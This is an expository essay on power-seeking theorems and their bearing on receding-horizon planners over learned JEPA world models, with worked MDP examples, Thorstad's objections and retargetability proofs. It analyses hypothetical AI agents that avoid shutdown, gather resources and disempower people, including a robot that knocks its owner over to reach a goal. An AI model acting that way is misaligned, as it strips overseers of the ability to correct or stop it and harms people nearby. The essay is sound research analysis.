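# Power-seeking theorems and receding-horizon planners over learned world models

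## Planners that look a few steps ahead in a learned model

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that pursue an objective. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best known of them in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They showed that in certain environments, most objectives make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. The agent in their proofs knows its environment exactly, considers an unlimited future and always acts optimally.

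A receding-horizon planner searches a model for a good short sequence of actions, carries out the first one or few, observes the result and searches again. Engineers also call this model predictive control. In many recent versions, the model is a neural network that has learned from recorded video how a scene changes when a robot acts, and its predictions are sometimes wrong. Because these planners look only a few steps ahead and may rely on an inaccurate model, it is not obvious that the power-seeking theorems apply to them. The question has some practical importance because *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) proposes this kind of planner as the route to assistants with human-level intelligence.

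### States, actions and objectives

The theorems are stated for Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP describes an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action. An objective, or reward function, gives every state a score.

In an invented example, a cleaning robot has five states and starts at its Dock. From there it can switch itself off, which takes it to Off, a shutdown state (one the agent cannot leave), or it can go to the Hall. From the Hall it can drive to the Kitchen or the Study and stay there permanently. The owner scores the Kitchen at 1 per step, because the crumbs are there, and Off at 0.5, because it saves electricity. The other states score 0.

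A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every state. To compare policies, the theory adds up the scores that each one would collect, with later scores counting for less. It multiplies a score that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1:

V = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, switching off at the Dock is worth 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 4.5. Driving to the Kitchen is worth 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1, since the robot spends the first step in the Hall and earns nothing there. A policy that achieves the highest possible V from every state is optimal, and here the optimal policy drives to the Kitchen. At γ = 0.4, Off is worth more than the Kitchen, 0.33 to 0.27, because the Kitchen's higher score no longer makes up for the delay in the Hall. The two choices tie at γ = 0.5. The sum has no last term, so what happens a hundred steps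 from now still counts slightly toward the choice at the Dock.

### One cycle of a receding-horizon planner

A planner that works from camera images has a learned model and a goal instead of such a table of states and scores. RoboJEPA, a system for robot arms built largely at Meta, is a good example because Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) published its full settings in *RoboJEPA*. A person gives the system one photograph of the finished task, say a cup held above the table. Each cycle on the real arm then goes as follows.

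1. The encoder, a network that turns images into lists of numbers, converts the current camera pictures into a latent state, the internal vector that stands for the situation. The goal photograph has gone through the same encoder once, at the start.
2. The planner draws 4,096 random candidate plans. Each plan has five actions, so the planning horizon H is 5. An action is a movement of the gripper in three dimensions plus a command to open or close it, which makes 20 numbers per plan.
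3. The world model, the network that has learned to predict the next state, predicts the latent state after a plan's first action. It then takes that prediction as the starting point for the second action, and so on to the fifth.
4. The planner gives each plan a cost, ‖ẑ − z_g‖₁, where ẑ is the fifth predicted state and z_g the goal state. This is the total of the absolute differences between the two vectors. The four states on the way there do not enter into it.
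5. The planner keeps the 20 cheapest plans, computes their mean and spread, and draws 4,096 new plans around that mean. It goes through 15 rounds of this in the first cycle and 10 in each later one.
6. The arm carries out the first two actions of the final mean plan. The cameras take new pictures and the next cycle begins, with the three unused actions as its first guess.

An episode allows 20 actions, or ten planning cycles. Each cycle after the first scores 40,960 plans, which takes about 200,000 one-step predictions. Zholus and colleagues spread this work over a cluster of GPUs, so planning takes only several seconds even with their largest model.

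*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for carrying out only two actions before searching again. A longer horizon lets the planner take more of the future into account, but each prediction builds on the last, so errors accumulate and the plan gets worse. Replanning from a fresh observation removes the accumulated error. The number of actions carried out per cycle varies between systems but stays small. In the earlier robot planner described in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the arm carries out one action before planning again. The planner in *Stuck in Place* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) uses a horizon of five chunks of five actions each, or 25 environment steps, and carries out one chunk per cycle.

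Step 5 is one of three common ways to search. The cross-entropy method, which RoboJEPA uses, samples plans, keeps the best few and samples again around them. Model-predictive path-integral control, or MPPI, also samples plans, but it averages them with weights that fall off exponentially as the cost rises, so mediocre plans still have a small effect on the result. Gradient descent differentiates the cost through the world model and adjusts the actions directly. Planners can combine these methods. The one in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) picks the best plans and then applies the exponential weights to those alone. The computing budgets are small compared with what finding an exact optimum would take. In the comparisons in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the two sampling methods simulate 9,000 plans per decision,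 and gradient descent simulates 3,000, each with a backward pass to compute the gradient.

Step 4 varies too. Lee and Choi's planner counts all the predicted states, not only the last, with about half the weight on the last and about 3% on the first. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* also tests replacing the plain distance to the goal with a terminal value function, a learned estimate of how well things will go after the horizon ends.

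None of these systems stores a policy in the sense of the previous section, but each has one implicitly, because its search ends in some action for any situation. They can therefore be compared with the theorems by asking whether the search picks the action an optimal policy would take. The match with the formal definition is loose, however, because random sampling can produce different actions in the same situation, and a planner that starts from its previous plan depends on its recent past as well as the present state.

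### JEPA planners and who builds them

RoboJEPA is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a family of world models that LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA predicts the latent state of the next image rather than its pixels, so it doesn't have to reproduce details such as the flicker of leaves in the background. It learns from recordings of what a robot or a simulated agent saw and did, without a task description or the reward signals that systems such as Dreamer and TD-MPC need in training. A JEPA planner typically receives its objective at the time of use, as a goal image. Such a planner is goal-conditioned, and its cost is the distance between the predicted latent state and the latent state of the goal.

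In a well-known failure of such training, the encoder maps every image to the same vector, which makes prediction trivially perfect and the model useless. Developers avoid this either by keeping an encoder from earlier training fixed, as RoboJEPA and *V-JEPA 2* do, or by adding a term to the training loss that forces the vectors to spread out, as Maes and colleagues do. For a comparison with MDPs, it matters more that most JEPA world models are deterministic, as Huang (2026) points out in *VJEPA*. They predict one next state and give no probabilities, so if the cleaning robot's wheels slipped one time in ten, the model could not represent that.

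Many groups are building these planners in 2026. Meta's research lab FAIR has trained RoboJEPA models with up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of robot video. Its former chief AI scientist, LeCun, left Meta and started Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) to develop world models, with a reported $1 billion of seed funding (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues 2026), a collaboration between AMI, New York University, INRIA in Paris and Brown University, presents a planner that uses several stacked world models. The model of Maes and colleagues has only 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. Lee and Choi's work comes from Seoul National University, and *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues 2026) comes from the software company Unity and Boston University.

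These planners are still limited. The largest RoboJEPA model grasped an object in 67% of 30 attempts, lifted and held one in 50%, and moved one to a target place in 27%. We can judge the risk from that robot arm without a theorem. The design is worth studying because of what the same planning loop would do with a far better model, a longer planning horizon and more consequential objectives.

### The informal claim behind the theorems

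The theorems formalize an idea older than any of these systems. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 and 2014, that highly intelligent agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. An intermediate goal is convergent if reaching it raises the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Acquiring resources helps with almost any final goal, and so does continuing to operate, since an agent can't achieve anything after it is switched off. Turner and colleagues retell an extreme example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis might rationally turn the whole planet, including its people, into computing hardware.

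The cleaning robot is a small example of the pattern. Suppose the owner moves the crumbs, so that the Study scores 1 and the Kitchen 0. The robot's destination changes, but its first move does not, because it still has to leave the Dock without touching the switch. But if the owner gives Off a score of 1 and the Kitchen 0.5, the optimal robot shuts itself down at once. The thesis therefore has to be about most goals rather than all of them, and "most" needs a definition before anyone can prove it.

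Other researchers have doubted the thesis altogether, arguing that it reads human drives into machines that have no reason to share them. Turner and colleagues list LeCun himself among the doubters, for a 2019 article with Zador. They respond to this dispute with theorems that replace "highly intelligent agent" with "optimal policy in an MDP" and "goal" with "reward function". They define POWER, a measure of how much an agent can achieve from a given state, and then ask which actions are optimal for more reward functions than others. The answer depends on the structure of the environment and doesn't assume that machines resemble people. However, the theorems cover optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to extend them to the policies that real systems learn.

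### Five assumptions that the planners break

Exact optimality is the first of the theorems' assumptions to fail for these planners. The RoboJEPA planner returns the average of the good plans it has found. It may never have scored that average, and a better plan may exist. If the theorems' conclusion depended on perfect optimization, it would have little bearing on any physical machine. But if it held for every procedure whose choices shift in the right way when the objective changes, it might apply even to a crude search.

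The theorems assume scores are added up over an endless future, but a planner with H = 5 simulates only five steps. This difference can change which action the planner chooses. Suppose the cleaning robot scores plans by their last predicted state. With H = 1, it compares 0.5 for Off with 0 for the Hall and flips the switch. With H = 2, it compares 0.5 with 1 and drives away. An option beyond the horizon therefore seems to have no effect on the choice unless a terminal value function accounts for it. It is also not clear in advance how repeated re-planning affects a machine that keeps discovering options it could not reach in simulation a moment earlier.

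The theorems also assume that the policy is optimal for the environment's true transition probabilities. A planner optimizes against its learned model, so a search over thousands of plans can turn up some that score well only because the model is wrong. Recordings of robots at work may contain few examples of a robot that someone has switched off. What a network trained on them predicts for that state, and whether its errors make shutdown look better or worse than it is, are empirical questions.

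When Turner and colleagues make claims about "most objectives", they count over reward functions that can assign any score to any state. People choose the cost function of a real planner, and in JEPA systems it is nearly always the distance to a single image. The objectives in use may therefore be atypical of the set Turner and colleagues count over. LeCun narrows the range further by adding fixed guardrail costs to the task cost. Hu and colleagues also warn that distance in latent space may not reflect how close an outcome is to the task's goal.

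The last assumption is that there is a single level of decision, with one policy serving one objective. In the planner of Zhang and colleagues, the top level plans toward the final goal, its predicted states become subgoals for the level below, and only the lowest level chooses movements. No person writes those subgoals. Such a planner might produce "stay switched on" as a subgoal on its own, or it might be unable to represent that subgoal. The theorems cover only one level of decision, so they do not show which is true.

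## What the theorem about optimal policies proves

Turner and colleagues start from an MDP without rewards. The states, actions and transition probabilities stay fixed while the reward function varies. Their best-known result, that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown, depends on a series of definitions and is narrower than its reputation suggests. The cleaning robot at its Dock, choosing between Off and the Hall, is a small example that shows most of the steps.

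### Options as lists of visits

To compare actions without mentioning rewards, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by where it takes the agent. Fix a starting state, a policy and a discount rate γ. The state visit distribution f gives every state s′ one number, its expected number of visits, where a visit t steps from now counts γ^t:

f(s′) = Σ γ^t × P(the agent is in s′ at step t)

At γ = 0.9, a robot that starts at the Dock and switches off at once has a visit distribution of 1 for the Dock and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for Off. A robot that drives through the Hall to the Kitchen and stays there has 1 for the Dock, 0.9 for the Hall and 8.1 for the Kitchen. Every visit distribution adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 here, so policies differ only in how they divide the same discounted time among the states.

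A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of visits times score. With scores of 1 for the Kitchen and 0.5 for Off, this gives 8.1 and 4.5, as before. Calculating value this way separates the environment, which determines the possible visit distributions, from the objective, which determines the scores. Turner and colleagues can then treat the agent's options at a state as the set of visit distributions that policies can produce from there. Off has one such distribution, and the Hall has two, one for each room.

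An agent that can stay in either of two rooms can also alternate between them, but alternating is never better than staying in the room with the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call the visit distribution produced by alternating "dominated" because no reward function makes it the only best choice, and they ignore dominated distributions in several of their proofs.

### POWER

Philosophers sometimes define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, the optimal value V*(s) measures how well an agent in state s can achieve one goal, so its average over many reward functions measures how well the agent can achieve goals in general. Turner and colleagues adjust this average in two ways:

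POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the score for being in s right now, which the agent can no longer influence. Multiplying by (1−γ)/γ turns the remaining sum into an average score per step, because the sum would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Their first example has eight states. From the start state, the agent can enter a shutdown state, go left or go right. Left and right each lead through an entrance state to a pair of states, one upper and one lower. On the right, the agent can stay in either state of the pair or move between them. On the left, it can stay in the lower state, but from the upper state it has to go straight back down.

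Suppose every state's score is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state the agent collects the same score R forever, so V* = R/(1−γ). Subtracting R leaves γR/(1−γ), and multiplying by the factor in front gives R, so the state's POWER is the average of R, which is 1/2. In the lower right state, the best plan is to spend every later step in whichever of the two right-hand states scores higher. Its POWER is therefore the average of the larger of two uniform draws, which is 2/3 (the largest of n draws averages n/(n+1)). The lower left state's POWER is between these two values, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), or about 0.59 when γ = 0.9, because the agent can visit the upper left state only every other step.

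An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. The definition compares actions, so the agent need not gain any POWER. In the far-sighted limit, as γ approaches 1, the robot's Dock has POWER 3/4, the Hall 2/3 and Off 1/2. Going to the Hall therefore seeks more POWER than switching off, although it also gives up an option.

How much POWER an agent loses by taking an action depends heavily on whether it can undo the action. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1−γ) times the range of possible scores. At γ = 0.99, with scores between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.01. A far-sighted agent therefore loses almost no POWER by walking across a room, and large losses come from irreversible steps such as shutdown.

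Empowerment, which is older than POWER, uses information theory to measure how much an agent's actions can affect what it observes n steps later. In a deterministic world, it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Empowerment requires choosing n, and Turner and colleagues show an environment in which the result keeps changing depending on whether n is odd or even. POWER uses a discount rate instead of a cutoff.

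### Counting objectives by orbit

POWER measures states, but the claim about shutdown concerns actions. An action's optimality probability is the chance that an optimal policy takes it when the reward function is drawn from some distribution. In the eight-state example with uniform random scores, a direct calculation (not in the paper) gives 47% for going right, 29% for going left and 24% for shutdown as γ approaches 1.

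These percentages depend on the distribution over objectives. If the only possible objective assigns 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else, then shutting down is certainly optimal and the shutdown state has the highest POWER. A theorem about "most" objectives therefore needs a way to count them without assuming a particular distribution.

Turner and colleagues count objectives within orbits. The orbit of an objective contains every objective that can be made by rearranging its scores among the states. The robot's scores are 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. The 1 can go to any of five states and the 0.5 to any of the remaining four, so the orbit has 20 members. Distributions over reward functions also have orbits. If every state's score comes independently from the same distribution, reordering the states doesn't change the distribution over reward functions, so its orbit has a single member.

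One quantity is at least as large as another "for most objectives" if, in every orbit, at least as many members make the first strictly larger as make it strictly smaller. This is a weak sense of "most", since an even split satisfies it and so does an orbit full of ties. But the condition has to hold in every orbit, whatever scores one starts from.

The eight-state example shows why a majority like this exists. Consider any objective for which going left is optimal and going right is not. If each left-hand state swaps scores with its right-hand counterpart (entrance with entrance, upper with upper, lower with lower), the right side offers everything the left side offered before, and the left side offers no more than the right side did. Going right is therefore optimal after the swap, and going left is not.

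The exchange never sends two different objectives to the same one, because repeating it restores the original. So each objective that requires going left is paired with a different one in its orbit that requires going right, and there are at least as many objectives of the second kind as of the first. Some objectives that require going right have no such partner. If the two upper states score 1 and everything else scores 0, the exchange leaves the objective unchanged, and going right is better because the agent can stay in the upper state there. The general lemma has the same form. If a single permutation reverses every case in which one quantity is smaller than another, then the first quantity is at least as large as the second for most objectives.

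### Proposition 6.9: every discount rate, but an exact copy

Proposition 6.9 generalizes this argument. Suppose that at some state an agent chooses between two actions, and that each leads to a region the agent can reach in no other way. Suppose also that swapping pairs of states, all taken from these two regions, turns every visit distribution available after the first action into one available after the second. Then at every discount rate from 0 to 1, the second action leads to at least as much POWER and is optimal at least as often, for most objectives. Both advantages are strict if scores are independent and identically distributed and the second region also contains an option that some objective makes uniquely best and that has no counterpart in the first.

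The word "every" makes the condition hard to meet, because the copy has to match step by step, including the states the agent passes through. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that randomly generated MDPs are unlikely to meet their conditions. Their informal example is a robot crossing a room with a vase, where breaking the vase removes options and adds none.

Shutdown usually fails the test. In the eight-state example, the agent is in the shutdown state after one step and stays there, but going left takes it through the entrance first. No relabeling turns "one state forever" into "the entrance once, then another state forever". The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, overlooks this and takes the proposition to rank shutdown behind both directions at every discount rate. A counterexample is the orbit of eight objectives that each give one state a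 score of 0 and the other seven a score of 1. If the 0 falls on the left entrance or on the lower left state, shutdown is optimal and going left is not. If it falls on the shutdown state, the reverse is true. In the other five cases both are optimal. So at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, shutdown is optimal for seven of the objectives and going left for six.

### Corollary 6.14: shutdown avoidance in the long run

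The result about shutdown requires an agent whose choices aren't affected by the score from passing through an entrance once. As γ approaches 1, the optimal policy depends on the average score per step over an endless future, and a state the agent visits only once doesn't affect that average. Only the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run matters. Turner and colleagues call these shares a recurrent state distribution. The robot at its Dock can reach three such distributions: all its time in Off, all in the Kitchen, or all in the Study.

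Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run patterns. It requires that relabeling turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, and that no state in either set also appears in a pattern outside both sets that could be uniquely best. Then, for most objectives, policies that maximize average reward end up in the larger set at least as often as in the smaller one. This symmetry is much easier to find than the one in Proposition 6.9 because the routes to the patterns don't have to match.

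Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state in which the agent can stay forever. If at least one other such state exists, average-optimal policies for most objectives end up somewhere other than the given state. If a third exists, the opposite tendency provably does not hold.

This corollary, rather than Proposition 6.9, implies shutdown avoidance when combined with the fact that an agent can't leave a shutdown state. An agent that ends up elsewhere must therefore never have entered one. The same isn't true of ordinary states, since a robot that tends not to idle forever in the middle of a room may still cross it. Among the 20 objectives in the robot's orbit, 12 give the Kitchen or the Study a higher average score than Off, 6 favor Off, and 2 result in a tie because both positive scores fall on the Dock and the Hall, which the robot only passes through.

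Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man, keeping the rules of the game but varying the objective. Death leads to one fixed "game over" screen, while survival leaves thousands of other long-run patterns open. So for most objectives the average-optimal policy avoids dying immediately, even though most of those objectives don't resemble the game's score.

The corollary covers the limiting case of an agent that weighs the distant future as heavily as the next step. Turner and colleagues also prove that optimality probability varies continuously with γ up to that limit, so a strict advantage at the limit persists when γ is close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on the scores. Take the scores 1, 1, 1, 0 and −10 for the robot's five states, which again gives an orbit of 20. On average reward, 8 objectives favor leaving the Dock, 2 favor Off and 10 tie. At γ = 0.9, listing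 all 20 (a check that is not in the paper) gives 7 for leaving, 9 for Off and 4 ties. When the −10 falls on the Hall, for instance, crossing it contributes −9 to the discounted total, and the rooms beyond add at most 8.1. So at an ordinary discount rate, there is no general guarantee that most objectives lead the robot away from the switch.

### More POWER is sometimes a detour

These results do not show that optimal agents go where they have the most power. Turner made roughly that claim about an early version of the theory and withdrew it after Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out the mistake. His correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, includes a counterexample that Shah suggested.

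A school leaver can go to college, which leads to two possible careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. Trade school keeps all three careers open, because college is still possible afterwards. If each career's score is uniform between 0 and 1 and the schools themselves score nothing, then in the far-sighted limit trade school has POWER 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws, and college has POWER 2/3. But the best career requires college in two cases out of three, and a person who wants such a career has no reason to go to trade school first, so college is optimal with probability 2/3 and trade school with probability 1/3.

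Turner and colleagues give the abstract version of this example in an appendix and conclude that an action can lead to more POWER and still be optimal less often. Leading to more POWER and being optimal more often go together under the conditions of Proposition 6.9, where neither action leads to the other's region. They don't at the school leaver's decision, because trade school also leads to college. Turner writes in the correction that predicting where optimal policies go requires knowing where they start.

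### The limits that Turner and colleagues state

Besides optimality, Turner and colleagues' proofs assume a finite, fully observed MDP, whereas most real tasks are only partly observable. They expect the main conclusions to generalize but have not proved it. They also state that the results do not prove that a hypothetical superintelligent system would seek power. Turner and Tadepalli's later theorem replaces optimality with retargetability, the property that a procedure's choice changes when its objective is permuted.

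Other limits concern the strength of the tendency. Turner and colleagues share the intuition that an environment with a million ways to stay active and one way to shut down should produce a stronger incentive than an environment with two of each. But they leave open whether a theorem that holds for a million permutations guarantees more than one that holds for a single permutation. The definition of "most" cannot settle this, because it only requires the tendency to hold for at least half of the objectives that are not tied.

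"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also notes that AI designers try to specify a good reward function, so an objective in use is not an arbitrary member of its orbit. The paper leaves open whether, when or why a policy that seeks POWER takes power away from other agents. The definition of POWER includes no other agents. It measures one agent's prospects in an environment with fixed transition probabilities, so a person in the room would be represented only through those probabilities.

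No theorem in the paper extends the results from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources, but several remarks suggest such an extension. Turner and colleagues interpret their results as suggesting that an optimal policy would usually seek power in the real world, and not only in a game such as Pac-Man. They also conclude that maximizing control will often involve resisting shutdown and perhaps monopolizing resources. Their most specific remark is a conjecture, extrapolated from the results, that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents in the environment.

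### From useful to pursued to catastrophic

Thorstad's main objection starts from that last step. In the argument that AI systems with many different goals will seek power and permanently disempower humanity, he separates three claims that its defenders tend to conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would pursue them to a degree that, if successful, permanently disempowers humanity. The argument depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which in Thorstad's view the theorems do not establish.

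Thorstad mostly accepts Goal Realization but thinks it proves less than it appears to. POWER is the ability to achieve goals, so an agent that seeks it may only be putting itself in a good position to achieve a goal such as saving the whales. This is right, so the word "power" in the theorems should not carry its political associations. The best reply is that the theorems are still not empty. The trade school example shows that POWER and optimality do not always go together, so it takes a proof to establish when they do.

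Thorstad argues by analogy against the step to Goal Pursuit. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. A defender of the theorems can answer that these values belong in the objective. A reward function in an MDP scores whole states of the world, so an agent with Thorstad's values gives low scores to states in which it has robbed a bank, and its optimal policy does not rob one. The theorems' count of objectives already includes this one. In the model, the optimal policy is by definition the one that best serves the objective.

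The reply works only for systems that behave like optimal policies for some objective, and Thorstad notes that philosophers dispute whether advanced AI would. It also makes the conclusion depend on which objective a system has, and he denies that a well-trained system could just as easily have ended up with any permutation of its values.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a question of degree, since most people want some money but very few want to rule the world. The theorems don't measure how far an agent will go. Optimality doesn't limit this either, so any limit on acceptable means has to come from the objective. Suppose the robot's owner stands in the doorway between the Dock and the Hall, and the robot can reach the Kitchen only by knocking the owner over. If the objective gives no weight to the owner's safety, the optimal policy knocks the owner over. It would do the same if the Kitchen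 were worth only 0.01 more than Off, instead of 3.6 more.

Thorstad would answer that capable systems will have such limits, because they learn human morality from their training data. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect every living person with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence about what language models understand, but weaker evidence about what a system would do, because the question was hypothetical. It is very little evidence about a planner that minimizes the distance between two latent states. Still, the doorway example shows only that optimality alone does not rule out harmful means. No theorem in the paper addresses the empirical question of whether such means would be available on a catastrophic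 scale and would help.

### From avoiding shutdown to gathering resources

Thorstad argues that the conjecture about resources does not follow from shutdown avoidance. A tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people might struggle to stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the system would try. He considers two ways to get from shutdown avoidance to the conjecture. One is that keeping options open requires gathering as many resources as possible. He replies with the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people could close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The other is that agents seek POWER, but seeking POWER in the relevant sense is compatible with almost any goal.

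Theorem 6.13 supports a conditional version of the conjecture, although the paper does not spell it out. Suppose the resource is a key. An agent can settle in either of two open rooms, and if it picks up the key, it can also settle in any of eight locked ones. The locked rooms outnumber the open rooms, so by Theorem 6.13 average-optimal policies end up in a locked room for most objectives, and they need the key to get there. If the rooms' scores are independent and identically distributed, the best room is locked in 8 cases out of 10. With two open rooms and one locked room, the key is necessary in only 1 case out of 3, and the example matches the trade school again. Average-optimal policies therefore tend to gather a resource when the outcomes that require it outnumber those that do not. For money, energy and computing power, this seems plausible for an agent that could affect much of the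 world, and much less so for a robot that has to put a cup on a shelf. Whether taking the key leaves someone else without one is a separate question.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published a different model in 2015 that addresses resources directly, and Thorstad (2024) describes it in detail in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The model divides the universe into regions, and an agent allocates resources among them over a finite number of steps to maximize the sum of the regional utilities. The agent has no objection to draining a region it is indifferent to, and it strictly prefers to do so if the resources would better serve its objective elsewhere. This is the strongest available reply on the resource step because it does not depend on an argument about shutdown. Thorstad thinks the model might establish catastrophic pursuit if its premise were true, but the premise concerns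 how an agent trades one region's welfare against another's, which is already a point of disagreement between people who worry about AI and people who don't. His objection is reasonable, since a system that values the regions where people live will not drain them merely because it is indifferent to some other region.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's most inventive objection is to the counting of states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the reasoning that made shutdown unattractive now implies that most objectives lead the agent to enter Dreamland. Either this easily solves the shutdown problem, so the threat was never durable, or a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland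 as roughly one outcome. In the second case, Thorstad argues, counting states was never a good guide to behavior.

Suppose 100 Dreamland states replace the shutdown state in the eight-state example, and every state gets an independent uniform score. In the far-sighted limit, the best place to settle is in Dreamland more than 95% of the time. If all 100 states must share one score, they count as a single draw, and the figure falls to 24%, the same as for ordinary shutdown.

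The best reply accepts the part about sophisticated agents but rejects the conclusion. The theorems count objectives that can score each state separately, so they apply to a real system only if its objective distinguishes the states in the count. An objective about the cup's location does not distinguish one dream from another, but it does distinguish many arrangements of the kitchen, which the system can bring about only while it is running. Counting can therefore still be a good guide if it includes only outcomes the objective distinguishes. This is also why Dreamland would not be an easy solution in practice. Designers would have to make the system's objective depend on which sheep it counts, and if they had that much control, they could simply give shutdown a high score.

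## Which planning procedures the wider theorem covers

Turner and colleagues' theorems about optimal policies do not apply directly to physical robots, because no robot's planner always finds the optimal policy. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. A procedure is retargetable if changing its objective can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another. They prove that retargetable procedures have the same power-seeking tendencies as optimal ones. Many crude selection rules are retargetable, but whether a real planner is depends on how it generates the plans it compares.

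### Pac-Man with three endings

Turner and Tadepalli explain the idea with a version of Pac-Man that has three possible endings: a ghost kills him immediately, he survives and ends up with an apple, or he survives and ends up with a cherry. An objective gives each ending a score. The six ways to assign the scores 10, 5 and 0 to the endings form an orbit of six objectives, and an agent that picks the highest-scoring ending survives under four of them.

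| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Ending chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry |

Four of the six objectives favor staying alive, because two of the endings require it.

Let p(X | θ) be the probability that a procedure with objective θ picks an ending in the set X. Let A contain the ghost and B the two fruits. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation φ of the scores reverses every preference for A, so that p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ) whenever p(A | θ) > p(B | θ). For the agent in the table, swapping the ghost's score with the apple's does this. No permutation works in the other direction, because it would have to match the four objectives that favor the fruits with only two that favor the ghost.

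The definition does not require the agent to be rational. An agent that picks the lowest-scoring ending is also retargetable. So is an agent that ignores its objective and picks an ending at random, because it gets a fruit two times in three and so has no preference for the ghost that would need reversing. An agent that always picks the ghost is not retargetable, because no objective changes its choice.

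### The counting proof

A single permutation guarantees that at least as many objectives favor B as favor A. Theorem 3.6 extends this to n permutations. Suppose that for each orbit there are n permutations, φ₁ to φₙ, that each turn every objective favoring A into one favoring B. If the new objectives all belong to the set under consideration, and no two permutations ever produce the same objective, then in every orbit at least n times as many objectives favor B as favor A.

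The proof counts objectives. Suppose m objectives in an orbit favor A. A permutation never sends two different objectives to the same one, so φ₁ turns these m into m different objectives that favor B. Each permutation from φ₂ to φₙ produces another m. These groups do not overlap, so at least n × m objectives favor B. In the Pac-Man table, m and n are both 2, and two swaps produce the four objectives that favor survival. Swapping the ghost's score with the apple's turns the two objectives that favor the ghost into (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5), and swapping it with the cherry's turns them into (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10).

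The theorem settles whether a million ways to stay active create a stronger tendency than two, which Turner and colleagues had left open. The guaranteed ratio grows with the number of copies of the smaller set that fit into the larger one. In the eight-state example, an agent that avoids shutdown can settle in any of three other states, so avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit, counting ties. The cleaning robot has two rooms as alternatives to Off, so the guaranteed ratio is two, which matches the count of 12 objectives to 6. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in the full game of Pac-Man, dying immediately is average-optimal for perhaps only one objective in a million.

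### Rules that look only at scores

Proposition A.11 lists seven selection rules that have this tendency when B contains n copies of A:

- choosing an optimal option;
- choosing at random among the optimal options, if several tie;
- choosing the worst option;
- choosing each option with a probability proportional to e^(score/T), known as Boltzmann rationality, where the temperature T sets how much randomness there is;
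- drawing k options uniformly at random and taking the best of them;
- satisficing, which means choosing at random among all options that score above a threshold;
- quantilizing, which means choosing at random from a top fraction of the options, such as the best 10%.

The strength of the preference for fruit varies. A satisficing Pac-Man with a threshold of 3 favors the fruits under two of the six objectives and is indifferent under the other four, which still meets the definition of "most". A Boltzmann-rational Pac-Man at T = 1 picks a fruit 99.3% of the time when the ghost scores 5, the apple 10 and the cherry 0.

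Many rules qualify because Theorem A.13 covers every rule whose choice depends only on the number of options and their expected scores. Under such a rule, swapping two options' expected scores also swaps their probabilities of being chosen. The theorem also requires that B contain n copies of A, and that the permutations producing these copies leave C, the whole set of available options, unchanged.

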